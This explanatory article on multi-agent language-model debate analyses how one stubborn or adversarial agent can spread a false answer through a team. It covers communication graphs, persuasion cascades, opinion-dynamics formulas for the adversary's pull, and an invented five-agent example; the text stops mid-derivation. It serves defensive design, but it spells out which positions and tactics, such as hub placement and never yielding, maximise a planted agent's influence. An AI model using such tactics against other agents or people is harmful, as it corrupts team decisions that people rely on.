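# How communication structure and team size limit one member's influence in teams of language-model agents

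## How agent teams exchange answers and how one member can mislead them

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained to continue text) that software supplies with instructions, a record of earlier messages and often tools such as a web browser. A multi-agent system runs several agents and passes text between them. Some teams divide the work, so that one agent plans, another writes code and a third reviews it. Other teams give every agent the same question and have them compare answers, in the hope that they will catch each other's errors.

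Agents that exchange answers can catch each other's errors, but they can also spread them. A member that gives a false answer with a plausible reason may persuade the members that read it, and they may then persuade others. How far the false answer spreads depends on who reads whose messages, in what order and for how long, and on how the team combines several answers into one. The team's designer makes these choices in advance.

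*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 141 studies of teams that compare answers. It defines "multi-agent debate" as two or more agents discussing the same task, where they can put opposing arguments over several rounds. The definition excludes a single agent that criticises its own draft and a pipeline in which each agent only passes its work to the next.

### The debate procedure

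*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic procedure. Several copies of one language model each answer the question alone. Software then adds the other copies' answers and reasoning to each copy's next prompt and asks for an updated response. This step repeats with the new answers. The copies can disagree at the start because the model picks its words partly at random. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes this random sampling as the usual way to get varied opening answers.

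One member "hears" another when the other's message appears in its prompt, and is "persuaded" when it changes its stated answer to match the other's. Both words describe only these observable events, not what happens inside the model.

A round is one cycle of reading and revising, but papers count rounds differently. Li and colleagues number the opening answers, which members write alone, as round 1, while Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, number them as round 0. A "two-round" debate may therefore contain only one exchange, as in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), where each member sees every peer's answer once before giving its final answer. In the example below, the opening answers come before round 1.

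Members can write simultaneously, each working from the previous round's messages, or sequentially, each reading what earlier speakers have just written. Motger and colleagues counted 151 debate designs in 141 studies, of which 47.0% were simultaneous and 42.4% sequential. Speaking in sequence gives the first speaker an advantage because its answer can anchor all the later ones.

After the members exchange answers, the team needs a way to choose a final one. In 52.3% of the surveyed designs, the members decide jointly, most often by majority vote. In 39.1%, a separate agent called a judge reads the debate or a summary of it and decides. A star-shaped team may leave the decision to its central member, and a chain may leave it to its last. Some teams talk until all members agree, so they can also fail by running out of time before they settle on an answer. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli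 and Wattenhofer, 2026) distinguishes this failure from settling on a corrupted value.

### One question, five members

Du and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a word problem about counting the gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595 gems.

Suppose five members, A to E, sit in a ring, and each receives messages only from its two neighbors. E has instructions to defend the answer 385, which it gets by reversing the last clause of the problem, as if there were twice as many rubies as emeralds. C tries to answer correctly but subtracts 35 twice, a mistake that one of the models makes in Du and colleagues' illustration. The messages in this example are invented.

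| Member | Hears | Opening answer | Message in round 1 | Message in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E, B | 140 rubies, 280 emeralds: 595 | "E has a point about the wording. I had the clause backwards, so 70 emeralds: 385." | "B still has 280 emeralds, which is the misreading I made: 385." |
| B | A, C | 140 rubies, 280 emeralds: 595 | "A agrees with me. C is 35 emeralds short: 595." | "A has rechecked the wording and withdrawn 595. On that reading: 385." |
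| C | B, D | 140 rubies, 245 emeralds: 560 | "B and D both find 280 emeralds. I took off 35 twice: 595." | "Both neighbours confirm it: 595." |
| D | C, E | 140 rubies, 280 emeralds: 595 | "E reverses the clause and C subtracts twice: 595." | "C has corrected its slip. E offers no new argument: 595." |
| E | D, A | "The wording is a trap. There are half as many emeralds as rubies, so 70: 385." | "Read the last clause again. Anyone with 280 has it backwards: 385." | "A has checked this independently: 385." |

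A vote on the opening answers gives 595, with three of the five votes. E persuades A in round 1, but a vote after that round still gives 595, three to two. A vote after round 2 gives 385, three to two.

B's change of mind decides the outcome, although B never received a message from E. It received E's claim from A, an honest member with a good record on the question, and couldn't tell that the two votes for 385 came from one source. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of onward spread a persuasion cascade. If all five members had heard one another, B would have read E's argument in the first round, but it would also have read D's rebuttal before the final vote. Adding channels spreads both misleading arguments and rebuttals, and it isn't obvious in advance which will have more influence.

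### Chains, rings, stars, trees and complete graphs

A communication graph shows which members of a team can send messages to which others, with members as points and channels as lines. In *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a member's answer in each round is based on the question, its own previous answer and memory, and messages from its neighbours in the graph. Information can move between two members only along a channel, so a claim needs at least one round for each channel it crosses.

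The five members can connect in several common shapes. In a chain, each member connects to the next, and connecting the two ends makes a ring. In a star, one member (the hub) connects to each of the others (the leaves), and the leaves do not connect to each other. A tree branches out from one member at the top. For example, A connects to B and C below it, and B connects to D and E below that. In a complete graph, every member connects to every other.

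Density is the number of channels present divided by the number possible. With $n$ members and $m$ two-way channels,

$$D = \frac{2m}{n(n-1)}.$$

Five members allow ten channels.

| Shape, five members | Channels | Density | Steps between the two most distant members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Star | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Tree, as described | 4 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Complete graph | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |

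A chain, a star and a tree with the same number of members have the same density, but a hostile member at the hub of a star reaches everyone in one step, while one at the end of a chain reaches only one neighbour. Density therefore doesn't measure the influence of a member's position. It also changes with team size. A ring has density 2/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for five members and about 0.11 for twenty, though each member hears exactly two others in both cases. Comparing a sparse team of five with a sparse team of twenty therefore requires counting neighbours as well.

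Papers also use the name "chain" for different structures. In Liu and colleagues' chain, messages travel both ways and every member speaks in every round. Chataigner and colleagues run their chain once, from first to last. Each member sees only the previous member's decision and reasons, and the last member's answer is the team's answer. The chain in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* also runs one way, but each member sees the answers of all the members before it, and all the members vote at the end. A false claim by the first member therefore reaches the last member directly in this chain, whereas in Chataigner and colleagues' chain it gets there only if every member in between repeats it.

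Stars vary in the same way. Chataigner and colleagues have the hub answer first, so the leaves read its opinion before forming their own, whereas the leaves in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* answer independently. A designer who reads that a star is safe or dangerous needs to know whether its leaves saw the hub's answer first.

Most teams use the complete graph. Motger and colleagues found it in 72.2% of the designs they surveyed, although that count includes two-member debates, which always form a complete graph if both members see each other's answers. They judge that the field adopted this structure by convention, without systematically comparing it with others.

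### Mistaken, faulty and hostile members

A deviant member is a single member whose claims differ from what the honest members would conclude. The cause of the difference determines whether the rest of the team can do anything about it.

An honestly mistaken member, like C above, works normally but gets this question wrong. It still reads its neighbours' messages and can abandon its wrong answer in the next round. On another question, it may correct the others.

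A faulty member makes repeated errors without intending to mislead, so correcting one answer does not fix it. It may have a weaker model or a badly written prompt. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, similarly distinguish low-performing agents from adversarial ones, which deliberately try to disrupt the group.

An adversary is a member instructed or built to mislead the others. Abedini and colleagues specify what their attacker can do. It controls one or more members through their prompts and can make them authoritative, persuasive and stubborn. A stubborn member never changes its stated opinion. The attacker cannot rewrite another member's instructions, add or cut channels, or speak out of turn. It has no information about the shape of the graph, and it runs on a model no better at reasoning than the honest members'.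 A design that withstands this attacker may still fail against one that can choose its position in the graph or flood the channel with messages.

Experiments do not always distinguish between these kinds. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, use "faulty" for members that are "clumsy or even malicious" and produce them in two ways. One method rewrites a member's instructions so that it keeps its role but adds errors that are hard to notice, which makes it closer to an adversary than to a clumsy member. The other leaves the member's instructions unchanged and corrupts its messages after it writes them, by default altering a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. Chataigner and colleagues replace a member's answer with a false one at one point in the discussion. The model generates any later answers as usual, with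 the false one still in its history, so the member can recover. A stubborn adversary repeats its claim in every round, so results from a single planted answer may understate its influence.

### Why members yield to their peers

The simplest reason agents revise their answers after seeing others' is that their prompts instruct them to. One of Du and colleagues' prompts presents the other agents' solutions and requests an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents"; a milder version offers those opinions as additional advice. Training may also contribute. Du and colleagues describe their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suggest this comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, or from training on human ratings of its answers.

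An agent can also have good reason to yield. Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where someone follows others because they may know something, from normative conformity, where someone goes along to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) separates the two by changing what a model is told about its peers. The task is to choose fruit to display in a room. In one version of the prompt, the peers have seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting, and in another they have not. In a further prompt, the model will keep working with these peers after the meeting. It is sensible to defer to a peer who has seen the room, but deferring to keep a colleague happy adds nothing to the team's knowledge and makes the team easier to mislead.

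A designer cannot simply make members ignore each other's answers, because the same openness that lets them be misled also lets them correct mistakes. C reached the correct answer, 595, because it gave weight to B and D, while A switched to the wrong answer, 385, because it gave weight to E. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) calls a change from wrong to right positive persuasion and a change from right to wrong negative persuasion. If members never change their answers, the team is only voting among independent answers, and exchanging messages adds nothing.

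*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) argues that instructions alone cannot make a model resist a wrong group while staying open to a right one. A model that faces a unanimous group has its own answer and the group's answer to work with, and an instruction to trust itself more tilts it towards its own answer whether the group is right or wrong. Reasoning through the problem afresh gives the model a derivation that does not depend on its peers and that it can check. Two quantities describe how exposed a member is to an adversary. Peer susceptibility is the weight its settled opinion gives to peers rather than to its own starting view. The attention weight is the share of its attention to peers that goes to the adversary.

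### A persuaded neighbour, a travelling claim, a changed verdict

"The attack succeeded" can mean that a neighbour of the deviant member adopted the false claim, that the claim spread to members the deviant never addressed, or that the team's verdict changed. In the ring, all three happened in that order, but none guarantees the next, and the verdict can change without the claim spreading at all.

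After round 1 of the gems question, E had persuaded a neighbour without changing the team's verdict. In a one-way chain whose last member decides, an adversary in the second-to-last place can change the verdict by persuading only that last member. An adversary may not need to persuade anybody. If two honest members say 595 and two others make the same mistake and say 560, a hostile fifth member that will settle for any false answer can vote for 560 and decide the result. In a large team, four members out of eleven may accept a false claim without changing the majority answer. That is still a failure if members act on their own answers, for instance by running code or sending a message, before anyone counts the votes.

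Chataigner and colleagues base their measurements on this separation. They run each network twice, once untouched and once with the planted answer, and compare decisions at three levels. For each agent, they record how often its decision differs between the two runs. For the network, they average this rate over the members the planted answer could have influenced. For the system, they record how often the final decision differs. The network average combines near and distant members, so finding out how far a claim travelled still requires looking at the members who did not hear directly from its source.

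They compare decisions because accuracy alone can hide the damage. In the gems example, C went from wrong to right and A went from right to wrong between the opening answers and round 1, so three of the four honest members were correct both times.

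## Calculating a stubborn member's pull before building the team

Comparing runs with and without a planted answer measures a deviant member's influence, but it requires building the team first. A designer can estimate that influence beforehand with equations that statisticians and sociologists wrote for groups of people. These equations treat each member's opinion as a number that moves towards the opinions the member hears. For a team answering a question, the number can be the probability a member assigns to the adversary's false answer. In the gems question, an opinion of 0.3 means a member gives 385 a 30% chance of being right. The equations average these probabilities rather than the answers, because a number halfway between 385 and 595 would mean nothing.

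The adversary's pull is how far the honest members' average final opinion moves when the adversary's opinion moves from 0 to 1. A pull of 0 means the honest members end up where they would have without the adversary's claim, and a pull of 1 means they end up agreeing with that claim completely.

### Opinions as weighted averages

Morris DeGroot published the simplest of these models in 1974. In each round, every member replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours'. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight that member $i$ gives to member $j$, then

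$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t),\qquad \sum_j W_{ij}=1.$$

A weight of zero means $i$ doesn't hear $j$. If a member at 0.2 gives half the weight to itself and a quarter to each of two neighbours, at 0.4 and 1.0, it moves to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.45.

If no member is stubborn, the opinions settle on one shared value under mild conditions (Golub and Jackson, 2010, cited in Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*). The exact requirement is that, after some number of rounds, at least one member's starting opinion has reached everyone (Noorazar, 2020, *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics*). The shared value is a weighted average of the starting opinions. Each member's weight measures its centrality, which is high when other members with high centrality pay attention to it.

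If all members keep the same share of attention for themselves and divide the rest equally among their neighbours, a member's centrality is its number of neighbours divided by twice the number of channels. In a complete graph of five, every member has a centrality of 4/20, or one fifth. In a chain of five, each end has 1/8 and each inner member has 1/4. The hub of a five-member star has 4/8, and it would still have one half with fifty leaves, because each new leaf adds one neighbour for the hub and one channel to the graph. Abedini and colleagues derive the same value for a star whose hub and leaves hold their current opinions equally firmly. An honestly mistaken hub therefore contributes half of the team's final opinion even if it listens to everybody.

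### Why one stubborn member wins among fully open ones

A stubborn adversary puts all its weight on itself. Suppose that it holds opinion 1 and that the honest members start anywhere below 1. Suppose also that they are fully open, meaning that they average as DeGroot's rule prescribes and keep no lasting attachment to their starting views. Let $g_i = 1 - x_i$ be the gap between member $i$ and the adversary. The adversary's own gap is zero, so it drops out of the average:

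$$g_i(t+1)=\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,g_j(t).$$

The rest follows in four steps.

1. The weights in this sum add up to 1 at most, so no gap can ever exceed the largest gap at the start.
2. A member that hears the adversary gives it some weight, which leaves less than 1 for the honest members. Its gap falls below the starting maximum after one round.
3. A member that hears that member averages in a smaller gap one round later, so its own gap falls below the maximum too. The reduction travels along one channel per round.
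4. If every honest member can reach every other through some path, each gap has shrunk by at least a fixed fraction after as many rounds as there are honest members. Another block of rounds shrinks it by that fraction again, and so on towards zero.

Every honest member therefore ends at opinion 1. This holds regardless of the team's size, the adversary's competence or how much attention the adversary gets, as long as at least one honest member gives it some. Earlier proofs assumed that every ordinary member trusts the stubborn one, but *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) showed that only one needs to. The paper also proved that the others still end at the stubborn member's opinion when members never see each other's probabilities. In this version, each member shows only a yes or a no, drawn at random with a probability equal to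 its opinion, and the others average what they see. That is closer to agents that state an answer without saying how sure they are.

Size does affect how long this takes. In a complete graph where honest members give half their weight to their own view and split the rest equally among their peers, a team of six closes 10% of the remaining gap to the adversary each round. If the honest members start at 0 and the adversary stays at 1, they reach about 0.65 after ten rounds. With the same weights, a team of 101 closes 0.5% per round and reaches about 0.05. Position also affects speed. In a six-member star, an adversary at the hub halves the gap each round, while one at a leaf eventually closes only about 5% of it per round, because its claim has to pass through an honest hub that also gives weight to four other leaves.

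A second stubborn member changes the outcome. Acemoglu, Como, Fagnani and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, studied groups whose members communicate at random and some of whom are stubborn. If the stubborn members disagree, the others never reach a consensus and their opinions keep fluctuating. The shape of the graph and the positions of the stubborn members determine how. In DeGroot's model, which has no randomness, the fluctuations disappear and the outcome is simple to calculate for a complete graph. If each ordinary member gives weight $w_a$ to the adversary and $w_h$ to an honest member that holds firmly to the right answer, the ordinary members settle at

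$$x=\frac{w_a}{w_a+w_h}.$$

If members give each other equal attention, one member that checks its answer against a reliable source and refuses to move would halve the adversary's pull to 0.5, whatever the size of the team. By the same calculation, an honest but wrong member would have as much pull as the adversary if a prompt made it stubborn.

### Members that stay anchored to their starting view

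Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model in 1990 by letting each member return to its starting view in every round. Abedini and colleagues apply it to language-model agents in this form:

$$x_i(t+1)=\gamma s_i+(1-\gamma)\,\alpha\,x_i(t)+(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Here $s_i$ is the opinion member $i$ formed before hearing from anyone, and $\gamma$ is the weight the member gives that opinion in every round. A share $\alpha$ of the remaining weight goes to the member's current opinion, and the rest is divided among its peers according to the attention weights $w_{ij}$.

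Once opinions stop changing, $x_i(t+1)$ equals $x_i(t)$, and solving for $x_i$ gives

$$x_i=(1-\psi)\,s_i+\psi\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad \psi=\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha+\gamma\alpha}.$$

These weights determine peer susceptibility, $\psi$. If a member gives 0.2 of its weight to its starting view in each round and 0.6 to its current opinion, 0.2 is left for its peers. Then $\psi$ = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so its settled opinion lies halfway between its starting view and its peers' opinion.

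The formula distinguishes two kinds of resistance. If $\gamma$ is zero, $\psi$ equals 1 for every $\alpha$ below 1, so a member that only changes its mind slowly still ends up fully persuaded, and DeGroot's result applies to it. If $\gamma$ is above zero, slowness does help the member resist. At $\gamma$ = 0.2, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.75 lowers $\psi$ from 0.8 to 0.5, because the member's starting view keeps the same weight in every round while its peers' weight shrinks. Abedini and colleagues suggest raising $\gamma$ with strict instructions or by tying a member's answers to a verified database, and raising $\alpha$ by telling the member to examine a peer's claim step by step before accepting it.

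In this model, the members' settled opinions are weighted averages of their initial opinions. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) concludes that a team with fixed parameters amounts to an ensemble, a fixed weighted combination of separate models. The adversary's pull is its weight in that combination, averaged over the honest members, and the designer can calculate it without knowing the question.

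### The pull from a hub, in a complete graph and from a leaf

Because the model is linear, the pull equals the honest members' average settled opinion when the adversary's opinion is set to 1 and every honest member's starting opinion is set to 0. In the derivations below, all honest members have the same $\psi$ and give the adversary the same attention weight $w$.

When the adversary is the hub of a star, each leaf hears nothing else. Its settled opinion is $(1-\psi)\cdot 0+\psi\cdot 1$, so

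$$p_{\text{hub}}=\psi.$$

The attention weight has no effect here, since the adversary has no competitors.

In a complete graph, all the honest members settle at the same opinion $x$. Each gives $w$ of its peer attention to the adversary, at 1, and $1-w$ to members at $x$. That gives $x=\psi\,[\,w+(1-w)x\,]$, and therefore

$$p_{\text{complete}}=\frac{\psi w}{1-\psi(1-w)}.$$

The denominator accounts for the adversary's indirect influence through other honest members. If honest members heard only the adversary, the pull would be $\psi w$. But they also hear each other, and each has already moved slightly toward the adversary's claim, which increases the total pull.

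When the adversary is a leaf, the honest hub and the honest leaves settle at different opinions, $c$ and $l$. The hub hears the adversary and the other leaves, so $c=\psi\,[\,w+(1-w)l\,]$. The leaves hear only the hub, so $l=\psi c$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$c=\frac{\psi w}{1-\psi^2(1-w)},\qquad l=\psi c.$$

In a team of $N$ members there are one honest hub and $N-2$ honest leaves, and their average is

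$$p_{\text{leaf}}=\frac{\psi w\,[\,1+(N-2)\psi\,]}{(N-1)\,[\,1-\psi^2(1-w)\,]}.$$

In a team of six members with $\psi$ = 0.5 and equal attention, $w$ = 1/5. An adversary at the hub has a pull of 0.50, and one in a complete graph has a pull of 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. If the adversary is at a leaf, the honest hub settles at 0.125 and the four honest leaves at 0.0625, for an average pull of 0.075. The honest hub halves the adversary's claim, and the leaves halve it again.

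The gap between the placements depends on how susceptible the members are:

| Peer susceptibility ψ (six members, equal attention) | Adversary at the hub | Adversary in a complete graph | Adversary at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row repeats DeGroot's result. Placement protects a team of fairly independent members much better than it protects a team of agreeable ones.

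The calculation also assumes that members divide their attention equally among their peers, but a persuasive adversary may get more than an equal share. If honest members gave the adversary half of their peer attention instead of a fifth, with $\psi$ still at 0.5, its pull would double to 0.33 in a complete graph and rise from 0.075 to 0.17 at a leaf. Its pull would stay at 0.50 at the hub.

Abedini and colleagues report a different number, the adversary's "share" of the average opinion of the whole team. That average includes the adversary's own opinion, which never moves, so the share is always larger than the pull:

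$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,p.$$

In the six-member example, the adversary's share is 0.58 as a hub, 0.31 in a complete graph and 0.23 as a leaf. An adversary that persuaded nobody would still have a share of 0.17. The share is the better measure if the team averages everyone's opinions, including the adversary's, while the pull measures the adversary's effect on the honest members.

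The difference matters when reading their conditions for a takeover, which they define as a share above one half. In a team of six, an adversary at the hub meets that condition once $\psi$ exceeds 0.4, although at that point the honest members still give more weight to their own starting views than to the adversary's. In a complete graph with $\psi$ = 0.5, the adversary would need two thirds of each honest member's peer attention. An adversary at a leaf could not reach a share of one half even if the hub listened to no other leaf.

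### From a shift in opinion to a changed answer

Teams act on answers, and a shift of 0.17 in a probability doesn't always change an answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each honest member of the six-member team starts with a 30% belief in the false one. With the adversary at the hub, the leaves settle at 65% and all answer wrongly. In a complete graph, the honest members settle at 42% and still answer correctly. With the adversary at a leaf, the honest hub settles at 39% and the other leaves at 34%, so they also answer correctly.

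If the honest members are instead nearly undecided, starting with a 45% belief in the false answer, their belief rises to 54% in the complete graph and all five switch. In the star with the adversary at a leaf, the honest hub reaches 52% and switches, while the four honest leaves reach only 48% and keep their answers. A modest pull can therefore change every honest member's answer on a hard question, even if it changes none on an easy one.

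This is why an attack success rate, which counts answers that turned wrong, need not match the pull even if the equations describe the members perfectly. The placements should still rank in the same order by both measures, and in Abedini and colleagues' experiments they did. Voting also adds a threshold that the equations lack.

### How well the equations fit language-model agents

Language-model agents don't calculate weighted averages. Researchers fit the equations afterwards to the opinions that the agents state.

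Abedini and colleagues tested six models on 100 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 from ToolBench, where the agents had to pick the right software tool for a request. In every round, each agent gave a probability for every option. The researchers first fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen equations to all ten rounds of discussion, then fitted them only up to round 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always predicting the average. The first figure in each cell is for CommonsenseQA and the second is for ToolBench.

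| Model | All rounds | Rounds 8 to 10, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.90 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.77 |

The average squared errors correspond to a typical error of about 0.05 in a stated probability for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.14 for Ministral 3 14B. Ministral's error is nearly as large as the whole pull in the complete-graph example, so for the weakest model the equations can distinguish a hub from a leaf but not much finer differences. Predictions improved when the researchers updated the parameters after each new round, which suggests that members' susceptibility changes during a discussion, although the pull formulas treat it as constant.

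The formulas also describe opinions that have settled, which Abedini and colleagues found usually takes fewer than ten rounds. The equations give a similar result for moderately anchored members. With $\gamma$ = 0.2 and $\alpha$ = 0.75, a complete graph of six moves about 94% of the way to its settled opinion in ten rounds but only 56% in three, so the formulas overstate the pull in a short debate.

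*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both models to older systems, all from 2024. Five copies of the same language model discussed an invented topic, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds, and a separate program scored the sentiment of each message. DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's rule almost exactly, with squared errors adding up to 0.009. Mistral Large fitted worst, at 1.10, and the researchers suspect that it combines its peers' messages in some other way.

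The estimates of openness were high. On average, the agents gave between 82% (GPT-4o mini) and 98% (Mistral Large) of their weight in each round to current opinions, including their own, and the rest to their starting view. Combined with the self-weights that He and colleagues report, these figures give a $\psi$ of roughly 0.77 to 0.97. In a complete graph of six agents with equal attention, one adversary would then have a pull of between 0.40 and 0.87. The example value of 0.5 for $\psi$ would have been far too optimistic for these agents. However, the prompt told them to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions.

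### Opinions that the starting views do not explain

In both models, opinions should stay between the lowest and highest starting views, because a weighted average can't leave the range of the numbers that go into it. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found many opinions that left this range. They put three copies of a language model in a one-way ring and had them diagnose a disease from its symptoms over five rounds, with no adversary. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, raised its probability for the correct diagnosis from 0.60 to 0.93, although no member had started that high.

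An overshoot of more than 0.10 occurred in 77% of the runs with Llama, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu attribute it to a hidden anchor, an opinion towards which a member keeps moving whatever it said at the start and whatever its neighbour says. Adding the anchor to the equations clearly improved predictions of unseen runs for Llama, made little difference for Qwen and made predictions much worse for gpt-oss. They therefore describe the effect as nearly specific to one model. They infer the anchor from the stated probabilities and have not shown that anything inside the model corresponds to it.

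On unseen runs, Pokharel and Dantu's Friedkin-Johnsen equations reached an R² of only 0.04 to 0.12, much lower than Abedini and colleagues reported. But the two papers measured fit differently. Pokharel and Dantu scored the change in opinions from one round to the next, while Abedini and colleagues scored the opinions themselves. Opinions often change little between rounds, so a model that predicts almost no change scores well on opinions and badly on changes. Abedini and colleagues' runs also included an adversary that pushed the others hard in one direction, which gave the equations a larger movement to capture. A high R² on opinions is good evidence of where members end up but weaker evidence of how they get there.

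Two further studies suggest that all copies of a model share a leaning. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents usually reached a consensus, as DeGroot's model predicts, but their final opinions depended very little on their initial ones. Probine and colleagues measured the same tendency in networks of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control. On discussions not used for fitting, the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted opinions no better than DeGroot's. Adding one fixed opinion towards which all members drift cut the error in predicting the average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. For Gemma 3, it helped on two of the three topics. A version of the model in which agents ignored each other did surprisingly well, and on some topics it did best.

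A shared leaning or a hidden anchor changes where the team ends up, but the pull formulas still hold. The starting view and the leaning now share the weight $1-\psi$, and neither depends on the adversary's opinion. However, if all members drift towards the opinion that their training favours, a fit without a term for the leaning can count that drift as mutual influence and overestimate $\psi$, the members' susceptibility.

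The estimates differ enormously. Leaving aside a small term for favouring like-minded peers, Probine and colleagues' fitted weights imply a $\psi$ of between 0.01, for Llama 3.1 on gun control, and 0.49, for Gemma 3 on the same topic. The figures from He and colleagues imply 0.77 or more. The subject probably explains part of the difference. Models have no trained view about an invented person called Noah, so they rely almost entirely on their peers' messages, whereas training has given them a definite stance on vaccines. The prompts and the ways of scoring opinions also differed. A value of $\psi$ measured on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to another, even for the same model.

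### What happens when opinions pass through words

In the equations, members read each other's opinions exactly. Real agents have to put the strength of a belief into words, and other agents have to estimate it from those words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) isolated this step by storing each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model turned the number into a spoken comment on a fictional town's transport policy, a second call to the model turned the comment back into a number, and a fixed formula updated the listeners' beliefs.

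Every model distorted opinions as they passed between agents. The two GPT-5.4 models exaggerated moderate views in both directions. Llama 4 Scout shifted every view towards the same side, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated on one side only, so that a belief of 0.35 arrived as 0.24. These small errors accumulated in groups of 20 very open agents, even though no agent was trying to mislead the others. The agents' beliefs averaged 0.50 at the start, so each group should have agreed on 0.50. GPT-5.4's group did, and GPT-5.4 mini's came close at 0.44, because their exaggerations roughly cancelled out. Claude's group agreed on 0.15 and Llama's on 0.01.

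Stronger anchoring limited the damage. When the researchers gave some agents a firm attachment to their starting views, the final beliefs matched the Friedkin-Johnsen prediction with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99 on all four models. That agreement is little evidence of whether language models revise their beliefs this way by themselves, since the formula outside the model did the revising. It does show that the distortion, like a stubborn adversary, is dangerous mainly to very open members. Nothing pulls them back to their starting views, so a small push in the same direction every round adds up.

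### Measuring susceptibility with a scripted partner

Estimates of $\psi$ range from 0.01 to 0.97, so a designer has to measure it for the model, prompt and type of question at hand. Under the hub formula, the adversary's pull on a leaf that hears only the adversary equals $\psi$, so the measurement needs only one honest member and one scripted adversary.

The designer runs the pair twice on the same question, each time until the member's opinion settles. The partner insists on one wrong answer in the first run and on another, about equally plausible, in the second. To estimate $\psi$, the designer takes the probability that the member gives to the first wrong answer in the first run and subtracts the probability it gives to that same answer in the second. The subtraction cancels the member's starting view and any built-in leaning, because they affect both runs alike. It also cancels any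 distortion that shifts every message by the same amount.

The estimate carries over to a larger team only if the member treats one voice among five much as it treats a lone partner. It also does not measure $w$, so for a complete graph or a leaf, the designer still has to assume how attention is divided. A cautious calculation would give the adversary more than an equal share.

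## Fully connected or sparse: how far a false claim spreads

With an estimate of $\psi$, a designer can start comparing communication graphs, which differ most simply in their number of channels. Removing channels slows a false claim down, because the claim has to pass through more members to cross the team, but it also leaves the adversary's neighbours with fewer honest members to compare the adversary with. In a complete graph of eight members, each honest member hears from the adversary and six honest members, whereas in a ring of eight, each of the adversary's neighbours hears from the adversary and only one honest member.

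### How many members a claim can reach in each round

In a ring, a claim travels in both directions and can reach at most two new members per round, so after $t$ rounds it has reached at most $2t$ of the $N-1$ honest members. In a complete graph, it reaches all of them in round 1.

| After round | Honest members reached, ring of eight | Honest members reached, complete graph of eight |
|---|---|---|
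| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |

In a two-round debate, the claim can reach at most four of the seven honest members of this ring, or four of the nineteen in a ring of twenty. It may reach fewer, since a neighbour that rejects the claim may pass on a rebuttal instead.

Corrections spread no faster than false claims. If only the member opposite the adversary knows the right answer, the two members beside the adversary first read it in round 3, when they are also reading the adversary's message for the third time. The delay protects distant members in a short debate, but not the adversary's neighbours. In a longer debate, the claim reaches everyone, and where opinions settle matters more than the delay.

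### The pull in a ring of six

The Friedkin-Johnsen equations give the settled opinions. As before, the adversary stays at 1, every honest member starts at 0, and $\psi$ = 0.5, so each honest member settles at half the average of its two neighbours' opinions. By symmetry, a ring of six has only three unknowns: $a$ for the two members beside the adversary, $b$ for the two members one step further out, and $c$ for the member opposite the adversary.

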